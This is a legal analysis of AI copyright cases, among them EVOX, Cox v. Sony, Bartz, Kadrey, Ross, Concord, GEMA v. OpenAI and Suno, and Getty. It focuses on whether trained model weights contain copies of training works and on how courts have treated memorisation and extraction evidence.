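The studios have also pleaded that Midjourney copied their works for training, and they are getting extensive evidence about it. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between the two sides requiring Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The *Andersen* artists got only Midjourney's LAION data in 2025, but in February 2026 they filed a third amended complaint that broadened the list of datasets, according to MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026).

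### EVOX and the photographs of cars

EVOX's pictures fall somewhere between a character and a style. The company photographs nearly every new car sold in the United States, usually against a white background and from a few standard angles. On 2 July 2026 it sued Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, the website where Stability and Runway had posted their models. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) has separate counts for training, generated images, distribution of a dataset, contributory infringement and removal of copyright notices, but none alleges that a trained model is a copy.

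EVOX can be far more specific about training than Andersen was in 2023, when she argued that a dataset of billions of images probably included her work. EVOX searched the English-language part of LAION-5B and found links to 103,957 of its registered photographs. Many of the links contain EVOX's own file names, which correspond to titles in its registrations. EVOX does have to explain why it waited to sue, because the Copyright Act sets a three-year limit on lawsuits and Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. It alleges that it could not have discovered the copying before July 2023.

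The training count is weak against DeviantArt. EVOX itself quotes the company's chief technology officer saying "we did not fine tune SD at all", meaning that DeviantArt used Stable Diffusion without further training. If so, someone else downloaded the photographs. The *Andersen* artists avoided this problem by alleging that the model DeviantArt copied already contained their works. EVOX has not pleaded that, so its direct claims against DeviantArt depend mostly on what DreamUp generates.

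To support its claim that the outputs infringe, EVOX sets its photographs of six cars beside pictures of the same cars from Stability, Runway and DeviantArt. It claims copyright in the combination of a camera level with the top of the wheel wells, a particular rotation of the car, soft shadows beneath it, grey reflections in the doors and clear windows, but not in the white background or the three-quarter view. The Ninth Circuit accepted this kind of claim in principle in *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), holding that copyright can protect a photographer's selection and arrangement of such elements. But the photographer lost at the pleading stage, because Nike's picture of Michael Jordan in a similar leap reflected different choices about setting, lighting and pose.

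The outputs EVOX cites may be closer to its photographs than Nike's photograph was to Rentmeester's. The defendants will probably answer that the similarities reflect the usual choices for selling cars, that a Ford Explorer has to look like a Ford Explorer, and that a model could have learned the look from other studios' photographs. They can also quote EVOX's statement that the generators reject approaches that differ from "EVOX's style", much as defendants in *Andersen* made good use of a plaintiff's careless wording.

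The count against Hugging Face relies on the distribution theory without the model theory, so it doesn't depend on what a model's weights contain. LAION published web addresses, but the Stanford Cars dataset, which Hugging Face hosts, contains the pictures themselves, including 225 of EVOX's. EVOX alleges that people have downloaded the dataset at least 90,000 times. EVOX also cites these files in its claim that its copyright notices were removed, evidently to satisfy the rule that such a claim requires an identical copy.

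EVOX Productions sued Midjourney separately on 30 July, with different lawyers. Its *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement* (2026) relies on Midjourney's admission in *Andersen* that it trained one or more versions on images from web addresses listed in LAION-400M, LAION-5B and another public dataset, DataComp. In 2023 the artists in *Andersen* had only a remark by Midjourney's founder about "a big scrape of the internet", so their lawsuit has made EVOX's easier to plead.

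EVOX alleges that Midjourney made further copies during training when it added noise to each photograph, because the noisy versions still contained protected expression. This is plausible for lightly noised versions but not for the noisiest ones, and EVOX would also have to show that the noisy versions stayed in memory long enough to count as fixed. EVOX describes the downloaded photographs as "compressed," but it is referring to the files in Midjourney's storage, not to anything that remains in the weights.

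### Cox v. Sony

The studios and EVOX also seek to hold the companies responsible for what their users do. Those claims became harder to win on 25 March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Cox provides internet service to millions of customers. A monitoring company notified it of more than 160,000 suspected infringements linked to its subscribers, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts, but the record companies thought this inadequate and sued. A jury found Cox liable for wilful contributory infringement in a case covering 10,017 works, and the federal appeals court upheld that finding but overturned a separate verdict of vicarious liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

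The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement, which Frankfurt Kurnit describes as one with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough.

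Seven justices joined the opinion, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but would have kept an older test, under which a company can be liable for knowingly making a material contribution to infringement.

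The change matters in California because the Ninth Circuit had applied a version of that older test to online services. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), it held that a computer system's operator could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material on the system and could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, but did not. Disney and Universal seem to have written their complaint with that test in mind. They alleged that they had asked Midjourney to adopt "these simple measures", filters that reject prompts for their characters or screen the results, and that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity. After *Cox*, refusing to install a filter cannot establish contributory liability by itself.

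### Midjourney's motion and the studios' reply

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt for judgment on the pleadings on the contributory infringement claim. This kind of motion is much like a motion to dismiss but comes after the defendant has answered the complaint. OpenAI had already succeeded with the same strategy, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). Midjourney argued that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement of infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox* and that the decision leaves room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. No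 ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December.

The studios have a reasonable argument. They alleged that Midjourney uses their characters to advertise its service and displays users' pictures of them on its public "Explore" page. A company that shows customers infringing pictures as examples of what they can make is doing more than Cox did. Midjourney says there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). That argument is better suited to summary judgment, because at this stage Judge Kronstadt has to accept the studios' allegations as true.

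Losing the secondary liability claim would not end the case. The studios' main argument is that Midjourney makes the pictures itself, and they plead secondary liability in case Midjourney answers that its subscribers make them, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. *Cox* concerns only responsibility for other people's infringement.

Midjourney could find support in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, the 2008 case about data in a buffer, where the Second Circuit also held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the recordings on its remote recording system. But those customers chose an existing programme to record. One of the studios' exhibits shows what Midjourney produced from the prompt "Superhero fight scene", which names no character. If Midjourney produced the studios' superheroes when the user hadn't asked for them, it is hard to say that the user did the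 copying.

*Cox* also leaves in place vicarious liability, which depends on control and profit and does not require intent. Midjourney's refusal to filter may still help the studios on that claim, because Midjourney already blocks some pictures and can evidently block others.

### What Cox may mean for the inducement claim in Andersen

*Cox* is probably a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs suing over published models than for those suing over online generators. Midjourney runs its model on its own servers, so a plaintiff can argue that Midjourney makes every picture. Someone who downloads Stable Diffusion runs it on their own computer, without Stability's involvement. Unless the weights contain the plaintiff's work, the plaintiff can hold Stability only secondarily liable for those pictures.

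Orrick let the artists' inducement claim proceed in August 2024 under *Grokster*, and inducement remains a ground for liability after *Cox*. The claim against Stability relies heavily on its chief executive's remark that the model "can recreate any of those" training images. A court could read this description of the product as promotion, but it did not tell anyone to recreate a copyrighted picture, so the artists will probably need more evidence of Stability's purpose. EVOX quotes the same remark and adds that Stability released the model free of charge and without filters. These additions help only a little. In *Grokster*, the Court treated a failure to filter as supporting evidence of intent but said it could not establish liability alone.

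Runway has the better chance of escaping the claim. Orrick relied on what Runway knew about the model and on the fact that Runway distributed it, but after *Cox*, knowingly supplying a product that some people misuse is not enough for liability. The artists would need to show that Runway encouraged infringement or that Stable Diffusion is tailored to it.

The artists can make the second argument only if their model theory succeeds. Stable Diffusion has obvious lawful uses, such as drawing a lighthouse that resembles nobody's picture, but those uses matter much less if installing the model copies the artists' works. *Cox* has thus made the inducement claim depend more on the "compressed copies" theory than it did in 2024. But if the artists can prove that the weights contain their works, they will have a direct claim against Stability and Runway for distributing them, and will need the inducement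 claim less.

The claim's label may also be a problem. A court applying *Cox* dismissed an inducement claim against Meta over song compositions because inducement is a theory of contributory infringement, not a separate cause of action, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The artists could fix this by relabelling the claim.

To claim secondary liability, plaintiffs would still have to identify infringement by someone other than the defendants. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed music publishers' first secondary claims against Anthropic in 2025 because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. EVOX alleges that users have generated copies of its photographs, but only on information and belief. To show that Hugging Face encouraged those users,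 EVOX cites, among other evidence, a post in which the company was "looking forward to the full public release of Stable Diffusion", but that post does not invite anyone to infringe.

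## Bartz, Kadrey, Ross and Concord: the model after the pleading stage

In *Andersen*, Orrick has so far assumed that the artists' allegations are true when ruling on the model. Three other cases have reached summary judgment, where the parties relied on evidence and argued mostly about fair use. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against a legal search company in Delaware in February 2025. That June, two judges of the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. None of the three judges decided whether a trained model is a copy of the works used to train it, although one assumed that it was.

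### Bartz: compressed copies taken for granted

Book authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over the training of the models behind Claude. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books in bulk, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a "central library" and used files from it for training.

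In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the copies that training involved. Anthropic made a working copy of each selected book, cleaned it, and converted it into tokens, which it copied repeatedly during training. The fourth item on his list was the finished model, which retained "compressed" copies of the books, "or so Authors contend and this order takes for granted". He described a model that had recorded the relationships between word fragments so completely that it had memorised the books almost verbatim.

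This passage is an assumption, though supporters of the *Andersen* artists, who had used the same word two years earlier, could easily mistake it for a finding. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup gave the plaintiffs the benefit of the doubt on disputed facts. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he assumed that the models had memorised all the training copies, which is far more than any extraction study has found. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), reports only that the models "allegedly may" have retained some compressed copies.

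Alsup still found the training to be fair use. He called it "quintessentially transformative" because the models learned from the books to generate different text. He extended that conclusion to any copies left in the weights, writing that if training "reasonably required making copies within the LLM or otherwise", those copies served the same transformative use (IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training LLMs Authors' Works Quintessentially Transformative* (2025) quotes the passage).

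It mattered a great deal that the authors had not alleged any infringing output. Alsup wrote that they challenged "only the inputs, not the outputs", and they pointed to the finished models mainly to shed light on the training. Anthropic also used software around the model to filter what users received, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. Alsup wrote that the authors would have a different case if users had received infringing text.

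He also relied on a comparison with human readers, who remember books and draw on them when they write. He thought it "unthinkable" to charge people each time they recall a book from memory. This is the weakest part of his reasoning about the model. A file of weights is an object that someone can duplicate and sell, unlike a person's memory, and the Copyright Act's definition of "copies" requires such an object. The lack of infringing outputs is a better ground for the result, because without them nobody outside Anthropic had obtained any of the authors' expression from the model.

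A later plaintiff could challenge two parts of the reasoning. Alsup's sentence about copies inside the model depends on whether training "reasonably required" them. A plaintiff could argue that it did not, because a developer can sometimes train a similar model that retains less by removing duplicates from the data, as the Stable Diffusion 3 team did with its test models. The filters may also be less reliable than the ruling suggests. Within months of the decision, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a Claude model, though J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff.

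Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated books in its library, holding that keeping them as a permanent, general collection was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with some of them. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion. Its legal exposure thus came from ordinary files on its servers. Because the case settled, no appeals court has reviewed the passage about the model.

### Kadrey: how much of the books Llama could reproduce

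By 2025 Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors were suing Meta for copying their books for training and for using file-sharing networks to obtain them. Judge Chhabria had dismissed their claim that LLaMA was itself an infringing work in 2023, and they had not repleaded it. What the model could reproduce was still relevant as evidence about fair use.

Meta had adjusted its models after their main training to keep them from memorising and outputting certain text, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025). Its expert then tried to extract the authors' books with adversarial prompts, meaning prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data. Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, accepted that even these produced no more than about 50 words from any of the books. In an 80,000-word novel, that is

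50 ÷ 80,000 = 0.06%

The evidence bore on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work. Nobody would use Llama instead of buying a novel if it could supply only a sentence or two. The authors had argued that Llama's ability to reproduce snippets harmed them, and that Meta had deprived them of the chance to sell licences for AI training. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. He reasoned that authors have no right to the market for training licences, since a fair use needs no licence.

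The test measured what a person could get from Llama, which had been trained not to repeat its sources, rather than what the weights retained, which is the issue in the model theory. The difference could matter for Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen plaintiffs, because Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Their standard test looks only at continuations of 50 tokens, usually fewer than 50 words, so a model could pass it at many successive points in a book without ever producing a longer extract in one go. The two results may both be correct, and Chhabria had no reason to reconcile them because no claim about the weights was before him.

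Judge Chhabria was much less favourable to AI developers in general than his judgment for Meta suggests. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes him as saying that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had not built a record to support the right one. He thought the most promising argument was market dilution, the idea that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones. He criticised Judge Alsup for paying too little attention to that harm.

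Dilution does not depend on the model theory, so Chhabria offered authors a way to defeat fair use without proving what the weights contain. A model that has kept no sentence from any romance novel could still generate thousands of romance novels, which could reduce existing authors' sales. Chhabria also identified regurgitation, where a model gives users the original text, as a possible market harm. That argument remains open to an author whose book a model can reproduce at length.

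### Ross: comparing 2,830 headnotes one by one

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a competing search engine and asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase, each with a legal question and good and bad answers taken from judicial opinions. LegalEase's lawyers had used Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and Ross trained its system on the memos.

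Most AI training cases involve a downloaded file that is plainly a copy. In *Ross*, the lawyers who wrote the training questions reworded what they took, and they had been told not to paste headnotes in directly. Ross said that the questions came from the judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Thomson Reuters had to prove that questions were copied from particular headnotes.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) decided whether one group of headnotes had been copied by comparing each with its training question and the passage of the opinion that the headnote summarised. The real documents are sealed, so he made up an example from the Supreme Court's *Feist* decision. The headnote defines originality as meaning that a work was "independently created and has some minimal degree of creativity". The training question uses the same words, but the Court's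 own sentence is longer and worded differently. A question that follows the headnote's wording rather than the opinion's is strong evidence that its writer worked from the headnote.

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of using 21,787 headnotes and asked for judgment on two batches. The first was 5,367 headnotes that Ross had left off a list of headnotes that closely quoted opinions. Thomson Reuters treated the omission as an admission, but Bibas found that it showed at most that the headnotes differed from the opinions, and he left that batch for trial. The second was 2,830 headnotes that the questions closely resembled, according to Ross's own expert. Bibas granted judgment on 2,243 of these and left the rest for the jury.

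Bibas relied on the same comparison for both halves of the copying element, finding that the lawyers had used the headnotes and that the questions took enough protected expression to infringe. Ross argued that only a nearly identical question should infringe, since a headnote contains little that is original. Bibas did not adopt that rule, but he agreed that a work with less protected expression requires a closer match. He ruled only where he thought no reasonable jury could disagree. Even for those 2,243 headnotes, a jury still has to decide whether some of the copyrights have expired.

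This proof of infringement was about as specific as possible, and it concerned only the training material. Thomson Reuters did not need to show that the search engine contained or displayed the headnotes. Ross had turned them into "numerical data about the relationships among legal words", which resembles how AI developers describe their models' weights. Bibas considered that conversion only under fair use.

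Bibas gave Ross the third factor, the amount taken, because its users received judicial opinions and never a headnote. Following the Second Circuit in *Authors Guild v. Google*, he looked at how much a copier makes available to the public as a competing substitute. Ross also won the second factor, since headnotes are not very creative, but it lost the first and fourth, which weigh most heavily. It had used the headnotes to build a product that did the same job as Westlaw, and Bibas found that this harmed both the market for legal research and a potential market in data for training legal AI. He treated that second market as obvious, but four months later Chhabria refused to count lost training licences at all.

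Ross appealed, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court considered only whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use was fair. Ross no longer disputed that LegalEase had copied the headnotes, so the decision does not decide how similar training material must be to the work it draws on. A footnote describes Bibas's comparison without reviewing it.

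TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court treated training as an intermediate step that made Ross's use "minimally transformative at best". Montgomery-Reeves also wrote that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", meaning that it returned existing passages and created no new expression. Bibas had made the same reservation. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test how far the reasoning applies.

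The reasoning in Ross should extend to some generative AI cases. In Bartz, Judge Alsup gave Anthropic considerable credit because Claude did not output copied text to users, but Ross's product did not output Westlaw's headnotes either, and Ross lost. Keeping the works from users is therefore not enough to establish fair use when the product competes with those works for the same customers. Novelists and illustrators will have more difficulty showing that a general-purpose generator has the same purpose as a book or a drawing. Westlaw and Ross both answered lawyers' questions, and Ross advertised itself by comparison with Westlaw. The Ross decision also does not bind the California and New York courts where most of the generative AI cases are pending.

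### Concord: a case with outputs

The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude repeated them on request. Their case therefore includes an allegation about Claude's outputs, which Alsup found missing from *Bartz*, a case against the same company in the same court.

In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed the Concord publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for users' infringement. The publishers had not identified any user who had infringed, and the lyrics their own investigators had obtained were not enough. They amended the complaint with more detail about other people's use of Claude and about the filters, or "guardrails", that Anthropic had built to block lyrics. In October 2025 Judge Lee let the amended claims go forward. She accepted that the guardrails supported an inference that Anthropic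 knew users were seeking lyrics, since it would otherwise have had little reason to build them.

Alsup treated Anthropic's filters as a reason why no infringing text reached users, while Lee treated them as evidence that Anthropic knew some users were seeking such text. Lee's inference carries less weight since *Cox v. Sony*, because knowledge without intent is no longer enough to make a company liable for its users' infringement, and a company that installs filters can argue that it intended to prevent infringement. The publishers are in a stronger position if they can show that Anthropic itself, rather than the user, reproduces the lyrics.

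The case moved on to summary judgment, with a hearing in October 2026. The evidence about outputs is quite different for lyrics than it was for the books in *Kadrey*. A model that repeats 50 words of a novel reproduces almost none of it, but 50 words of a 300-word song are a sixth of it and may include the whole chorus. Lyrics also appear on many websites, which makes memorisation more likely. A music publisher therefore has a better chance than most novelists of proving both that a model retains a work and that a user can get a valuable part of it from the model.

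### When training is fair use but the model can reproduce a work

A judge could rule that training is fair use and still analyse the finished model separately, because fair use depends on what a person does with a copy. In *Bartz*, Alsup separated Anthropic's library from its training, although both involved the same books. But *Bartz* also supports defendants who argue that a favourable ruling on training covers the model, since Alsup assumed the model held copies and analysed those copies together with the training files.

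Suppose a developer trains a model on the cartoonist's strip about the nervous dog, a court finds the training to be fair use, and the weights retain the strip closely enough for a short prompt to reproduce it. The developer can delete the training files once training is over. But the copy in the weights lasts as long as the product does, and the developer needs a justification for keeping that copy too.

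The justification is fairly good if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and effective filters stop the strip from coming out. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, Google similarly kept complete scans of library books but showed users only short extracts. After weeks of searching, the plaintiffs' researchers recovered no more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. The Second Circuit found the use fair partly because Google had designed the service so that nobody could read the books through it. On this view, the model may well be a lawful copy.

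The comparison fails if an ordinary user can get the strip by asking for it. The strip then substitutes for the cartoonist's work, which counts against the developer under both the third and fourth fair use factors. A court would still have to decide what infringes. It could treat the generated strip as a separate infringement, order the developer to pay for it or block it, and leave the model alone. Or it could find that a model which supplies the strip on demand is itself an unfair copy. That finding would put the product at risk, because section 503 covers copies "made or used" in violation of the owner's rights, and the word "used" may let a court reach a model that the developer made lawfully. Destroying a model over one comic strip would be extreme, though, and the statute permits other "reasonable disposition", which could mean further training to suppress the strip.

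Developers have the hardest case to defend when they publish a model's weights, as Stability and Runway did in *Andersen*. Anyone who received the model could remove any filter the companies supplied. If the weights contain an artist's picture, the companies cannot argue, as Anthropic could, that nobody outside has access to the copy. They can argue that people download the model to make new pictures, that it retains a tiny share of its training data, and that few users would bother to extract an old drawing. That argument is reasonable, and it may be enough for a drawing that only a specialist could recover.

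Companies that did no training have a further difficulty, because Alsup excused the copies inside the model as a by-product of training. The artists accuse DeviantArt only of copying the finished model, so it would need to show that its own use of the model was fair.

Under the model theory, a plaintiff can still have a claim after losing on training, but must first prove that the weights contain a particular work. In *Bartz*, the court assumed this in the plaintiffs' favour and still ruled against them on training. An author who can also show that the model outputs the work has a much better claim, but will usually have a straightforward output claim as well. The model theory then matters mainly for the remedy and for companies that distribute the weights.

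Judges may continue to avoid deciding whether a model's weights contain copies of the plaintiffs' works. The summary judgment motions in the OpenAI cases mainly concern downloading and training, and the Databricks dispute is about copying that may never have reached the final model. A judge who thinks training is fair use can assume, as Alsup did, that the weights contain everything the plaintiffs allege, and rule without deciding whether they do.

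## Munich and London: courts that ruled on whether a model is a copy

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, on whether a model is a copy, a question American judges have put off. On 4 November, Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court I held that two of OpenAI's language models contain reproductions of German song lyrics. The Munich court reached the same result about Suno's music generator in July 2026. Both courts had heard evidence, so they decided what the models contain, not just what a plaintiff may allege. Two of the three rulings are under appeal, and the third was open to appeal when the court issued it.

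### Nine songs and a few plain questions

GEMA, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. They include Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and "Bochum", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, but they disagreed about what the models had retained.

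*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (LG München I), describes a test in which GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, then for the chorus and the verses. The chatbot did no web search, so the answers had to come from the model. The publishers in *Cohere* could not be sure that their examples came from the model.

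ChatGPT returned the lyrics with some changes. OpenAI said that the answers were inconsistent and that GEMA's lawyers had provoked them by trying prompts repeatedly and by telling custom versions of ChatGPT to act as an expert who knows every song. But the court compared the answers with the originals and found that the models had memorised the lyrics. It ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers. Responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output, but not to one who asks a simple question.

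GEMA's lawyers gave the model a song's title and got back verses. Their instruction to act as an expert may have made the model more likely to attempt a song, but it contained none of the lyrics. The test was cruder than the extraction studies on books because the lawyers did not measure probabilities and, as far as the judgment shows, did not try songs from outside the training data. That control would probably have changed little for whole verses of a famous song.

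### Why lyrics in the weights are reproductions

Section 16 of the German Copyright Act and Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive both give authors control over reproduction. Article 2 covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies in any form. The Munich court asked whether the work was physically fixed and whether people could perceive it, at least indirectly. The US definition of a copy is similar and allows for the work to be perceived with the aid of a machine.

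OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text. It said that the weights reflect patterns from all the training data, and that the probabilities for each next word arise only when the model processes a prompt. GEMA answered that the weights are fixed once training ends, so the same prompt always produces the same probabilities. The randomness comes afterwards, when the software uses them to pick a word.

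GEMA's account could also explain the changes in the lyrics. Suppose a song runs to 250 tokens and the model gives the correct next token a probability of 99% every time. The chance of a flawless text is

0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

At a probability of 99.9% per token, it would be about 78%. A model can therefore retain a song very closely and still make a mistake in most attempts.

The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models, as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It did not think it had to settle in detail how memorisation works, and GEMA did not have to locate a separate block of data for each song. That seems right, since a file scattered in fragments across a hard disk is also a copy, as long as a machine can put it back together.

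Copyright scholars have criticised the ruling. Frosio (2025), in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, argues that the court misread how machine learning works and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, Andrés Guadamuz dislikes the language of "storage" and points out that authors have no exclusive right over memorisation, only over reproduction. He accepts, though, that the models could and did reproduce the lyrics. His objection does not defeat the court's reasoning, because the court asked whether people could get the lyrics back out of the models and did not assume that every trace of training is a copy. Frosio's objection is harder to answer when a model reproduces a work only rarely, a problem that arose in the *Suno* case.

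The Munich court issued separate orders for the model and its answers. The first forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in language models, as it did in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The second forbids it to reproduce the lyrics or make them available to the public in the chatbot's answers. OpenAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It must also disclose its revenue from the infringement and pay damages, in an amount still to be set. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had falsely attributed garbled lyrics to the songwriters.

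The order about the model is the more drastic of the two, because a filter could stop ChatGPT from answering questions about "Männer" but would leave the weights unchanged. OpenAI told the court that nobody can yet make a trained model unlearn a particular text. If so, OpenAI might have to take the model off servers in Germany or train a new one. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

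### The exception for text and data mining

European copyright law has no general defence like fair use. OpenAI relied instead on an exception for text and data mining, which EU countries had to adopt under a 2019 directive. It lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically for information such as patterns and trends, unless the owner has reserved the right.

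The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data but refused to extend it to copies that remain in the model. According to the published headnotes, copying during training does more than prepare for analysis. The parties also disputed whether GEMA had validly reserved its rights through a notice on its website, but the court's main reason did not depend on that.

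Commentators disagree about whether the exception covers training. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, writes that it does not apply to training itself. Open Future, in *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), reads the judgment as confirming that the exception does allow AI training, provided that the model does not memorise the works. Open Future's reading fits the court's reasoning better, since the court objected to what stayed in the weights. That reading may not help developers much, because OpenAI had told the court that it could not completely prevent its models from generating training texts, and the same judges used a similar point against developers in July 2026.

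### Suno and six melodies

The court decided GEMA's case against Suno on 31 July 2026. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Its claim covered only the music, not the lyrics or the sound recordings.

The court's orders treat the model separately from its outputs. LG München I (2026) begins with a ban on reproducing the songs in the United States to train a model. An English translation, Munich Regional Court I (2026), shows further bans on communicating the songs to the public by offering the service and on reproducing them in altered form in the outputs. Conventus Law's note on the case lists the remaining ban, on reproducing the songs by memorising them in the model on servers in Germany. Suno therefore infringed by keeping the songs in its weights, whether or not any customer ever heard one of them, and the outputs served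 as the evidence.

GEMA had given Suno each song's lyrics, title and a style tag, but nothing about melody or harmony. The judges reasoned that lyrics determine where the stresses fall but not the notes, so a matching melody must have come from the model. Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court rejected this argument because GEMA claimed only that the model had kept six songs. The defendants' argument in *Andersen* about the size of Stable Diffusion has the same weakness.

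In the OpenAI case, the court had described the models as taking over the lyrics completely. A music model discards fine detail when it converts recordings into numbers, but this time the court held that retaining part of a work's content is enough. It compared the loss of detail to an MP3 file, which drops sounds listeners do not notice, and the scattering of the information to a JPEG that loads in stages.

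The number of attempts is the weak point in the evidence. GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and the court accepted one matching output per song. If 176 attempts gave a single match, the rate is

1 ÷ 176 ≈ 0.6%

That is above the threshold Cooper and colleagues set for books, but they required an exact match of text, while the Munich judges compared melodies. The judges held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the weights and probabilities stay the same. They were right about that, but repetition does raise the odds of a coincidental resemblance. The judges thought they could exclude coincidence and refused to appoint an expert. GEMA could have tested for coincidence by giving Suno the lyrics of songs written after its training and counting how often it produced the real tune.

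The court rejected GEMA's argument that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a customer who may need 176 attempts cannot get a song at a time of their choosing. But it found that offering the model infringed a broader right of communication to the public, which does not depend on whether anyone retrieves the work.

The judges also read the text and data mining exception more narrowly. They wrote that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Suno also lacked lawful access to the songs because it got them by bypassing a YouTube download restriction.

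The judgment was not final when the court issued it, according to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represented GEMA. Suno could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which is hearing the OpenAI appeal.

### Getty and the "infringing copy"

Getty began its English case, like its American one, by claiming that Stability had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. English copyright covers acts done in the United Kingdom. By the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there and abandoned the claim, along with its copyright claim over outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its database right claim failed with them. Justice Smith therefore never decided whether training infringes. She later included wording to that effect in her order on permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to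 appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which differs from secondary liability in the United States. Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 apply to people who import, possess or deal in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". A typical case is a shop that imports pirated books it did not print. Under section 27, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed.

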